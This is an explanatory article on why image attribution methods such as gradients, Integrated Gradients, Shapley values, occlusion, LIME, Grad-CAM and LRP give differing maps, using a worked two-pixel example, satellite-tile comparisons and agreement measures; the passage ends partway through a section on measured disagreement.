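# Why attribution maps disagree between methods and are hard to compare across scenes

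## What an attribution map shows and what it takes to compare two

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output of a model. Many researchers call it a saliency map, and software usually displays it as a heatmap over the image. Researchers use these maps to check classifiers of chest X-rays, for example, or to find the parts of a satellite image that a model associates with untouched land. An attribution method is a procedure that computes the map from a trained model and an image. There are many methods, and they often give different maps for the same model and image. Even with a single method, the same kind of object or landscape can get a high number in one image and a low number in another.

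### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, with three per pixel for a colour photograph and often more for a satellite image. A convolutional neural network, for years the standard kind of classifier, passes this grid through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and produces one new grid, called a feature map or channel, per filter. The small network on the university teaching page *CNN Architecture Explorer* takes photographs of 32 by 32 pixels and first turns them into 32 feature maps of the same size. Pooling layers then shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, while the number of channels grows, until there are 128 channels of four by four positions. Each of these sixteen positions now has a vector of 128 values, called its activation. Positions with similar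 features have similar activations, which lie close together in activation space, where each axis is one of the layer's channels.

The last layers combine all these values into one number per class, the logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A model with a single yes-or-no output instead uses the sigmoid function, which converts one logit to a value between 0 and 1. Vision transformers now dominate computer vision, according to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026). They cut the image into patches and compute each patch's activation from a weighted mixture of other patches, and they also end in logits.

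The interactive tool CNN Explainer (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) displays the output of every neuron as a small heatmap while a network classifies, say, a coffee cup as *espresso*. These heatmaps show activations, which are easy to mistake for attributions. They show what each layer computed but not how much any of it mattered for *espresso*, because feature maps encode information for all classes at once, according to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*. An attribution map adds the link to one particular output, the target score, which can be the logit or the probability of any class, including one the model considers very unlikely.

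Most methods belong to one of six families:

- Gradient methods compute how fast the target score would change if a pixel changed slightly.
- Path methods, such as Integrated Gradients, add up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one.
- Occlusion methods replace part of the input and record how much the target score changes.
- Shapley methods, which come from game theory, treat pixels or regions as players and average what each one adds over all the orders in which the players could join.
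- Class activation methods, such as Grad-CAM, weight the feature maps of a late layer by their importance for the class and add them up into a coarse heatmap.
- Relevance propagation hands the target score back from layer to layer and divides it among the inputs of each layer by fixed rules.

Path, occlusion and Shapley methods need a baseline, a reference input or replacement value that stands for the absence of a feature. A uniformly grey image is a common choice. Some of these methods also satisfy completeness, which means that all attributions sum to the target score minus the score at the baseline. For example, if the target logit is 7 for a photograph and 1 for the grey image, the attributions sum to 6.

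### Three comparisons and what each one needs

A scene is one image, often large, that contains several patterns. A pattern is a recognisable kind of content that the model responds to, such as a wetland, a road or a dog's head. These two terms help separate three comparisons that people often confuse. In the table, "unit" means both the piece of image that receives one number and the scale used for that number.

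| Comparison | Target score | Baseline | Unit | Context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two methods on one image | Choose the same output for both | Use the same one wherever both methods need one | Convert both maps to a common one | Same image, so already fixed |
| Two regions within one scene | Same map, so already fixed | Same map, but check that it suits both regions | Decide between totals and averages per pixel | Shared, so the result holds for this scene |
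| One pattern in two scenes | Same output of the same model | Same for both scenes | Same scale, with no separate stretching of each map | Differs, and usually nobody can hold it fixed |

In an example from *Saliency Maps*, the network VGG-16 classifies a photograph of a dog with a book as *greyhound* with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient highlights the dog and some areas around the book, as does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The model, image and class are the same for all three maps, so the difference comes from the methods. We can't tell from this example which map is most faithful, meaning which best reflects what the model relied on, because nobody has an independent record of that.

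Comparisons like this go wrong most easily in the choice of target score, which includes the choice of class. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) uses *tiger cat* as the target, then *boxer*, then *yellow lady's slipper*, a flower that the network ranks as the least likely class of all. By Cai's standard, a good method should not highlight the animals when the flower is the target.

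The other part is the choice between logit and probability. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, show that the gradient of a class's probability equals that probability multiplied by the difference between the gradient of the class's own logit and the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. This product approaches zero as the probability approaches zero or one, which is why Woerl and colleagues worked with logits. A pixel that raises every logit by the same amount therefore gets a large value on the logit map but zero on the probability map. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) instead argues that gradients of the probability best capture an input's effect on a class. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024)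 found that the results of gradient-based methods fluctuate significantly between the two.

When comparing methods, using the same score for both maps matters more than which score is right. Default settings do not guarantee this. Cai notes that Grad-CAM typically starts from the logit, whereas Nishankar and colleagues describe occlusion as measuring a drop in probability. Someone who runs each method as it is usually described may therefore change the target score along with the method.

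Maps from different methods also lack a common unit. Nishankar and colleagues ran thirteen methods on eight networks and found outputs on "vastly different numerical scales", some with signs and some without. They took absolute values and rescaled every map to the range from 0 to 1. This is reasonable for comparing *where* two methods place importance, but it discards the amounts and the signs, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class looks the same as one that counts strongly for it.

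Comparing two regions within one scene is the safest of the three comparisons, since both numbers come from one map, but the result can still depend on whether attributions are totaled or averaged. Suppose a lake covers 400 pixels with an attribution of 0.01 each and a road covers 40 pixels with 0.05 each. The lake has the larger total, 4 against 2, but the road is five times as important per pixel. Both results are valid, since the total measures a region's overall attribution and the average measures how concentrated it is.

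Ratios between scores are also hard to interpret. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) conclude in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that it is unclear, and hard to test, whether an input with a score of 8 is twice as relevant as one with a score of 4. Nor does a score of zero reliably separate irrelevant inputs from relevant ones. In their earlier experiments on artificial logic problems, many methods gave scores above zero to inputs known to carry no information about the class. Standard Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so a region that speaks against the class looks the same as one that has no effect.

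Attributions for the same pattern in two scenes are hard to compare mostly because the context changes. Stomberg, Leonhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizing protected and anthropogenic patterns in landscapes using interpretable machine learning*, claim that several patterns in a single image can interact, so that similar patterns get different attributions in different images. Two patterns interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If a mountainside already brings a model's score for "protected land" close to its maximum, a wetland in the same image may add little, while the same wetland among fields may add a lot. Both attributions can correctly describe what the model computed.

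Schwenke and Atzmueller use the term "global comparability" to mean that a score of 5 in one sample is equivalent to a score of 5 in another. Most attribution methods explain one input at a time, which doesn't guarantee this equivalence. Because scores varied widely in their earlier experiments, Schwenke and Atzmueller judge that global comparability probably holds only "somewhat". They still assume that an important input scores high on average, because scores from many samples couldn't be combined without some such assumption. In *Opening the Black-Box*, a review of explanation methods for satellite and aerial data, Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) also warn that simply aggregating the explanations of single images can give erroneous results for some methods.

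Completeness does not make maps comparable across scenes, because it fixes the total attribution within each image and those totals differ. If one scene's score is 6 units above the baseline and another's is 2, a wetland that accounts for half of each total gets 3 in one map and 1 in the other. Per-image scaling, which divides each map by its own largest value or stretches it to its own range, makes the numbers look alike without making them comparable. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a chosen concept appears in an image, tested such stretching against scaling with bounds shared by all images. Stretching each map separately substantially increased the response on images that did not contain the concept.

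### Why a large satellite scene needs one scale

One attribution map is often enough to explain an ordinary photograph, but the point of mapping with satellite images is to compare places, and a single image can cover thousands of square kilometres, as Höhl and colleagues note. Researchers developed most explanation methods for natural photographs, and *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) cautions that they may not suit satellite data without changes.

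Stomberg and colleagues mapped Alvdal, a Norwegian municipality, in their study of protected and human-influenced land. The scene covers about 420 square kilometres at 10 metres per pixel. Mappers cut large scenes like this into smaller images called tiles. If a classifier accepts tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, each tile covers about 6.6 square kilometres, so Alvdal needs about 64 tiles, each with its own attribution map. A conservation office might want to mark all forest whose attribution towards "protected" exceeds 0.5. Suppose a uniform stand of forest crosses the edge between two tiles. The western part gets 0.8 because it is the only natural-looking pattern in its tile, while the eastern part gets 0.3 because wetlands fill the rest of its tile. The office's map would then show a straight boundary through the middle of the forest, where the software cut the image.

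The numbers in that example are invented, but similar jumps occur in real maps. Stomberg and colleagues show a satellite image in four tiles, with Grad-CAM maps whose intensities visibly do not match from tile to tile. Their figure is stronger evidence of the mismatch than of its cause, because neighbouring tiles differ in many ways at once. Showing that one pattern changed another's attribution would require altering the first pattern while leaving the second unchanged.

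Comparisons over time have the same problem. Alvdal lost a significant amount of tree cover between 2017 and 2020. An office might subtract the 2017 map from the 2020 map to find the clearings, but each clearing also changes the context of the trees still standing. Part of the difference between the maps may therefore appear in forest that nobody cut.

### When the model changes as well

All three comparisons assume a single trained model. Two models can also give different maps for the same image under the same method, which is a separate problem with different remedies. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between methods on one model from noise due to retraining the same architecture, and from differences between kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models.

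Retraining noise can be large. In 2023 Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of the network ResNet18 on the same ten classes of photographs, with different random starting weights. The copies had similar accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%, but the variation between their gradient maps was on average about 70% larger than the map they had in common. For a picture of a golf ball, the highlighted areas of some copies hardly overlapped. Averaging the maps of tens of networks removed most of this noise. However, averaging cannot remove disagreement between methods, because averaged Grad-CAM maps and averaged occlusion maps still come from different formulas.

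To separate the effects of different sources of randomness in training, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 models per setting. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, or which neurons were randomly switched off during training, separately and together. For pairs of models that predicted the same class for the same input, they counted how many of the highest-ranked features the two maps shared, using the same attribution method for both. Equally accurate models could base the same prediction on different features. On tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the lowest agreement, while on images the source of randomness made less difference. Apicella and colleagues treat low agreement as evidence about attributions, not as proof that the models work by different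 internal mechanisms.

In practice the two kinds of difference get mixed up. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) measured how much the maps of three chest X-ray classifiers changed between an early stage of training and a later one. It scored stability by overlap, the area highlighted at both stages divided by the area highlighted at either. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 looked most stable, scoring 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 came first with 0.690 and InceptionV3 scored 0.643. The third network, ResNet50V2, came last both times. A hospital that had tried only LayerCAM would have credited InceptionV3 with a stability that depended partly on the choice of method.

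## Why different methods assign different numbers to the same image

Attribution methods can disagree even on a model with only two inputs. Suppose a network reads two pixels with brightness a and b and computes the target score f = a·b². Both pixels equal 1 in the image, so the score is 1. The baseline is a black image, where both pixels and the score are 0. The gradient assigns 1 to a and 2 to b. Integrated Gradients assigns 1/3 and 2/3, Shapley values assign 1/2 to each pixel, and occlusion assigns 1 to each.

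All of these numbers follow correctly from their formulas. In the formulas below, f(x) is the target score of image x, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and x′ is the baseline.

### Gradients at the image itself

The plain gradient takes one pass forward through the network to get the score and one pass backward to get its derivative for each pixel:

gradientᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

For a·b², the derivatives are b² for the first pixel and 2ab for the second, which are 1 and 2 when both pixels equal 1. Brightening a by 1% raises the score by 1%, while brightening b by 1% raises it by about 2%. The derivatives describe the effect of small changes to the image, not how much of the score each pixel supplied. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. The final capital is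 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, so the gradient is 1.05 and 10, and an extra dollar should go into the second. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first.

Gradient times input gives the second kind of answer:

attributionᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

For the investments the results are 105,000 and 10,000. For the two pixels they are still 1 and 2, because both pixels equal 1. These sum to 3, although the score is only 1 higher than at the baseline. The formula extends the slope at the image in a straight line back to zero, which overshoots when the model is curved. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) points out that this makes zero an implicit baseline. A pixel with value 0 therefore always gets an attribution of 0. This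 is awkward for satellite images, because water is very dark in the near-infrared channel and the darkness itself may be the evidence.

Both methods miss a feature when the score has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The score is 0.993 higher than at x = 0, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Someone who looked only at the slope would dismiss x, even though it is the only input and produced the entire score.

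In SmoothGrad's average over N noisy copies, gₙ is the random noise in copy n:

attributionᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ ∂f(x + gₙ)/∂xᵢ

*Saliency Maps* reports that the usual advice is to use about 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected result for a·b² is 1.04 for a and 2 for b. The average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so it measures sensitivity in a small neighbourhood of the image. However, Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, and show that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The two versions can differ a lot. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the version without absolute values assigns it 0 and the version with them assigns it 1.

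### Gradients along a path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which measures the slope all the way from the baseline to the image:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, the software creates a series of images between the baseline and the actual image, averages the gradients at each, and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, the intermediate images are dimmed copies of the original. At brightness α, the derivatives of a·b² with respect to a and b are α² and 2α². Their averages over α from 0 to 1 are 1/3 and 2/3, which sum to 1.

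The method satisfies completeness because adding up the slopes along any path gives the total rise in the score between the path's two ends. It also recovers the full 0.993 in the example where the score had levelled off.

Completeness also helps catch numerical errors. Software uses between 20 and 300 intermediate images, according to Sarpong and Commey. If it divides the path for a·b² into 20 steps and takes the gradient at the end of each, it assigns 0.36 to a and 0.72 to b, which sum to 1.08 instead of 1. With 300 steps the total is 1.005. The excess is a calculation error, unlike the differences between the exact formulas.

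### Replacing parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. For each patch p, it compares the score before and after the replacement:

attributionₚ = f(x) − f(x with patch p replaced)

When the score a·b² equals 1, turning either pixel black reduces it to 0, so each pixel gets an attribution of 1. The two attributions sum to 2 because both pixels get full credit for the same score.

Shapley values avoid this double counting by adding the pixels one at a time. They require a value function v(T), which defines the score when only the features in a set T are present. In the simplest version, everything outside T takes its baseline value. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

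φᵢ = Σ over all T without i of [ |T|! · (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in T come before i when all d features arrive in random order. The second is the amount i adds when it arrives. With two pixels, a and b, whichever arrives first adds nothing and the other then adds 1, so each averages 1/2 over the two possible orders. The square has no effect here because each pixel is 0 or 1, and squaring leaves both values unchanged.

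Exact computation requires the score for every subset, which means more than a million images for 20 regions. KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates the values by regression instead. It hides various sets of regions, records the scores, and fits a linear function g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. When k of the d regions are visible, the image gets this weight in the fit:

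weight = (d − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose k of d regions) · k · (d − k) ]

With ten regions, an image with one or nine visible gets a weight of 0.1, while an image with five visible gets about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the complete image and for the baseline, so the fit must match both exactly, which is how KernelSHAP achieves completeness.

LIME fits the same kind of function but gives more weight to altered images that resemble the original. It chooses g to minimise:

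Σ π(z) · [ f(image with mask z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here π measures similarity to the original image and Ω penalizes complicated explanations. For a·b², suppose the original image gets a weight of 1, each image with one black pixel gets 1/2, and the black image gets 1/4. Without a penalty, the best fit assigns 2/3 to each pixel, for a total of 4/3. If all four images get equal weight, each pixel gets 1/2. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weights with LIME's standard ones and found that the choice of weights significantly changes how the methods divide non-linear effects among features.

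Users can easily miss such settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) gave LIME and KernelSHAP 200 altered samples each per case, but created LIME's by adding Gaussian noise and KernelSHAP's by replacing features with baseline values. The two methods therefore tested the model on different inputs before fitting anything.

### Attributions from inside the network

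Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over all positions of each feature map Aₖ to get one weight per map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ over all positions of ∂f/∂Aₖ(u,v)

map(u,v) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(u,v) )

Z is the number of positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The map shows where features that favour the class *on average* are active. In the example, if a and b are the two positions of a single feature map, their gradients of 1 and 2 average to 1.5, so both positions get 1.5. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and would give 1 and 2.

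Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a rule for dividing the score at each layer. Under the common ε-rule, unit i in one layer receives this relevance from the units j in the next:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε)

The product xᵢwᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, zⱼ is the total input of unit j including its bias (a constant added to the sum), and ε is a small number that prevents division by almost zero. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 with no bias, it passes 6 back to the first contributor and 2 to the second. Other rules treat positive contributions differently from negative ones. The result is a share of the score, calculated by following the network's computation step by step.

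This rule covers weighted sums but not products, so attributing a·b² requires another rule for multiplication. Suppose that rule divides each product's relevance equally between its two factors. In a network that computes (a·b)·b, a then receives 1/4 of the relevance and b receives 3/4. In a network that computes a·(b·b), each receives 1/2, even though both networks return the same score for every image. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes this objection to DeepSHAP, another layer-by-layer method, using a product of three inputs.

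A method is implementation invariant if its maps depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network computes it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP among the methods without this property, whereas Sarpong and Commey say LRP has it under standard rules. Whether LRP has it depends on the rule and the network. In a network whose only non-linear function is ReLU, the ε-rule above gives the same map as gradient times input, which depends only on the function. With other rules or other non-linear functions, invariance is not guaranteed.

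### Ranking, total and why none of the results is wrong

| Method | a | b | Total | What the number measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 | Effect of a tiny change, per unit of brightness |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 | That slope extended back to zero |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.2 | 1.04 | 2 | 3.04 | Average slope near the image |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Share of the rise when all pixels brighten together |
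| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Average gain when pixels switch on one by one |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | Loss when only this pixel goes black |
| LIME, weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | Slope of the best local linear fit |
| Grad-CAM, pixels as one feature map | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Activation times the average gradient |
| LRP, equal split of (a·b)·b | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | Relevance passed back through the network |

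Some of these methods differ only in the total they assign. The gradient and Integrated Gradients both assign b exactly twice as much as a, so their maps look identical once a program divides each by its largest value. The same is true of occlusion and Shapley values, which both assign the two pixels equal amounts. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign the same total but divide it differently between the pixels, so rescaling cannot make their maps match.

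Each method evaluates the same model on different images, which helps explain why they disagree. These images can be drawn as points on a square, with the black image at the lower left corner, the actual image at the upper right, a increasing to the right and b increasing upwards. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal between the two images. Shapley values average the two routes along the edges. Occlusion uses only the last edge of each route, and the gradient uses only the slope at the upper right corner.

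Shapley values approach Integrated Gradients when each feature is added in small steps instead of all at once. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature into many such steps and add the steps of all features in random order. For a·b² with two steps per pixel, the Shapley values are 0.42 and 0.58. With ten steps they are 0.35 and 0.65, and as the number of steps grows they approach the 1/3 and 2/3 of Integrated Gradients. The two methods therefore disagree because ordinary Shapley values switch each pixel on in a single step, while Integrated Gradients changes all pixels gradually. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the score is (x₁ + x₂)³ with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46.

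Sundararajan and Najmi find the first result a bit more principled. They also note that, with a black baseline, the edges of the square correspond to unrealistic images that mix black pixels with original ones. Neither point shows that the other calculation is wrong.

No method could give numbers that are right for every purpose, because one number per pixel can't describe an interaction between pixels. Blackening pixel a alone, pixel b alone, or both together lowers the score by 1. A map that matched all three results would have to assign 1 to each pixel but a total of 1 to the pair, which is impossible. Occlusion matches the single removals but not the joint one, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values match only the joint one. Ancona and colleagues prove a more general limit for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, the ε-rule of LRP, and DeepLIFT, a related propagation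 method. These methods correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

### Five choices that fix a method

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices. The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent. The reference is the input a method compares the image with, usually the baseline. The path is the route between the reference and the image. The perturbation distribution determines which altered images the method tries and how much each counts. The conservation rule determines what quantity passes back through the network and how each layer divides it. The table lists each method's choices, with a dash where a choice does not arise.

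| Method | Value function | Reference | Path | Perturbation distribution | Conservation rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gradient times input | – | Zero, implicit | – | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | – | – | – | Random noise | – |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Chosen baseline | Straight line | – | – |
| Occlusion | Score with one patch replaced | Replacement value | – | One patch at a time | – |
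| Shapley values | Must be chosen | Baseline or a set of images | All orders of arrival | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | Must be chosen | Baseline or a set of images | – | Masks with Shapley weights | – |
| LIME | Score of the altered image | Replacement value | – | Masks weighted by similarity | – |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | – | – | – |
| LRP, ε-rule | – | Zero, implicit | – | – | Score, divided by contribution |

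The value function, which defines the model's score when some features are absent, can matter as much as the choice between two named methods. One version of Shapley values replaces absent features with a fixed baseline, another averages over many baselines, and a third uses the expected score given only the features that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the third can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Their model computes y² and ignores x. In almost all of the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in the rare case they explain, both are 5. Either value alone is enough to identify this case, so the two features share the credit and x gets 11.25. In a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes, seven of the ten inputs had no effect on the prediction, yet all seven received nonzero attributions. The version with a fixed baseline gave them zero. Neighbouring pixels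 in an image also predict one another, so this third kind of Shapley value can highlight parts of a scene that the model ignored.

Changing the baseline also changes what an attribution measures. If the baseline for a·b² is an image in which a is 1 and only b is black, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to a and 1 to b. Koenen and Wright argue that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement between methods. In their simulations, many methods produced similar patterns of attributions once the data were centred on zero. But those simulations contained no interactions between features. In the two-pixel example, the interaction makes Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion disagree even though all three use the same baseline.

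Sarpong and Commey conclude that we can learn about the model from a disagreement only to the extent that the two methods share their choices. This rule is useful for reading maps, but some methods still suit a given task better than others. An official can use occlusion to test directly whether a model would still call an area protected without one wetland, as long as the replacement is sensible. To divide the whole score among all parts of the area, the official needs a method that satisfies completeness.

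### What the layer changes

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both have empty rows in the table, yet their maps look completely different. The table omits the choice that separates them, which is the layer at which the backward pass stops. Sarpong and Commey describe Grad-CAM and its relatives as attributions to an intermediate layer, enlarged by software to the size of the image.

The same attribution formula can give different numbers at different layers. Suppose the first layer of a network leaves pixel a unchanged and computes c = b² from pixel b, and the second layer multiplies a by c. Applied to the pixels, Integrated Gradients assigns 1/3 of the score to a and 2/3 to b. Applied to the first layer's outputs, it assigns 1/2 to a and 1/2 to c, because the squaring happens before those outputs and no longer affects how the score is split.

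Maps at the input layer have one value per pixel, so they can show a narrow road or the edge of a field. But they tend to follow low-level features, because the first layers of a network respond mostly to edges, colours and small textures, and everything the later layers detect depends on those responses. *Saliency Maps* notes that pixel-level methods can show the individual edges or spots that contributed most, and that gradients fluctuate strongly over small distances because training does not constrain them to be smooth. A wetland may therefore appear as scattered bright and dark dots instead of one region.

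Multiplying by the input makes a map look sharper, but part of that sharpness may come from the photograph, and Ancona and colleagues say it is unclear how much. A crisp outline in such a map is therefore weak evidence that the model used the outline.

Maps from deep layers usually form connected regions that people can name, because the activations in those layers can represent whole patterns, but the maps have low resolution. If a network reduces a tile of 256 by 256 pixels to 8 by 8 positions, each value covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 320 by 320 metres at 10 metres per pixel. Enlarging the map smooths the transitions between these squares but adds no information. Each position also draws on a much larger part of the image than its own square. High attribution at a position therefore shows where the relevant activation is, but the pixels that caused it may lie outside the square.

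Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it by a pixel-level map. This gives fine detail inside the regions that Grad-CAM highlights, but the product no longer has the meaning of either factor. LayerCAM can gain resolution by using earlier layers. An ordinary Grad-CAM map and a pixel-level Integrated Gradients map differ in both formula and layer, so only a test that computes both methods at the same layer can separate the two effects.

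### When methods must agree

Ancona and colleagues prove that, on a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion of single features, and the ε-rule of LRP all return each input multiplied by its coefficient. Shapley values with the same baseline do too, because each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added. The plain gradient returns only the coefficient, so it can rank the features differently, as in the investment example.

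Gradient times input and the ε-rule also agree on networks whose only non-linearity is ReLU, if ε is negligible. Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network has no biases. The proof by Ancona and colleagues doesn't need it, because their rule assigns part of the relevance to the biases. Without biases, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives the same map, because dimming the whole image by some factor switches no ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays constant along the path from black to the image.

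Sun and Sundararajan (2011) showed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree for every image and baseline if and only if the score is the sum of a multilinear function and separate functions of single variables. In a multilinear function, such as a·b or a·b·c, no variable appears with a power above one in any product. An example of a sum of single-variable functions is a² + b³. The test for this condition is to differentiate the score twice with respect to one variable and once with respect to another, which must give zero for every pair. For a·b², differentiating twice with respect to b and once with respect to a gives 2, so the condition fails. For a·b, the result is always 0, and both methods assign 1/2 to each pixel.

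Some other agreements concern particular settings:

- KernelSHAP equals the exact Shapley values if it uses every possible mask, the Shapley weights and no penalty. With a sample of masks it is an estimate.
- Grad-CAM shows the same pattern as the older method CAM on networks whose last convolutional layer feeds into an average over positions and then a linear layer. CAM takes its weights directly from that linear layer.
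- DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline, often comes close to Integrated Gradients. For Ancona and colleagues this is an empirical result, and it fails in networks that multiply activations with each other.

Current image models rarely meet these conditions. Vision transformers multiply activations in their attention layers, and most use smoother functions than ReLU. Methods that agree on one target score can also disagree on another. Suppose a logit equals 3a + b − 2, again with both pixels at 1 and a black baseline. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both attribute 3 to a and 1 to b. If the target is instead the sigmoid of this logit, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.57 to a and 0.19 to b, while Shapley values attribute 0.61 and 0.15.

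## How large the measured disagreement is

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

Of the 25 participants, 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. They noted that LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP divides up a probability. They judged whether two explanations disagreed by comparing which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

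### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. For example, suppose two methods each rank the same five regions of a scene. The ranks ignore sign, so a region with a strongly negative attribution ranks high.

| Region | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wetland | 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Forest | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
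| Road | −0.20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lake | 0.10 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Field | 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. For example, with k = 3, if method A's list is wetland, forest and road, and method B's is lake, wetland and road, both include wetland and road, so the agreement is 2/3.

Rank correlation uses the whole ranking. For n regions whose ranks differ by dᵢ, Spearman's formula is:

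ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

The rank differences are 1, 2, 0, 3 and 0, and their squares sum to 14. The correlation is therefore 1 − 84/120 = 0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation and −1 reversed rankings.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both lists contain | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain at the same rank | 1/3 |
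| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both lists contain at the same rank and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over a chosen set of features | 0.30 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of chosen features that both methods put in the same order | 0.60 |

The top-k measures depend heavily on the number of features. COMPAS, one of the datasets in the study, describes criminal defendants by seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two lists of five share at least three features, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average. A feature agreement of 0.7 would therefore be no better than chance on COMPAS, but it would be far above chance for the top five of 100 regions.

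None of the six measures takes the size of the attributions into account. If method B gave the five regions 100, 3, −2, 1 and 0.5, all six measures would equal 1. Yet the wetland's attribution is less than twice the forest's under method A, and would be 33 times the forest's under method B. Even perfect agreement on these measures therefore doesn't justify applying one threshold to both maps.

### Strong agreement on regions and almost none on pixels

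For their image experiment, Krishna and colleagues used ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC. People had outlined the objects in these photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP attributed the prediction to the outlined regions, while the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad attributed it to individual pixels.

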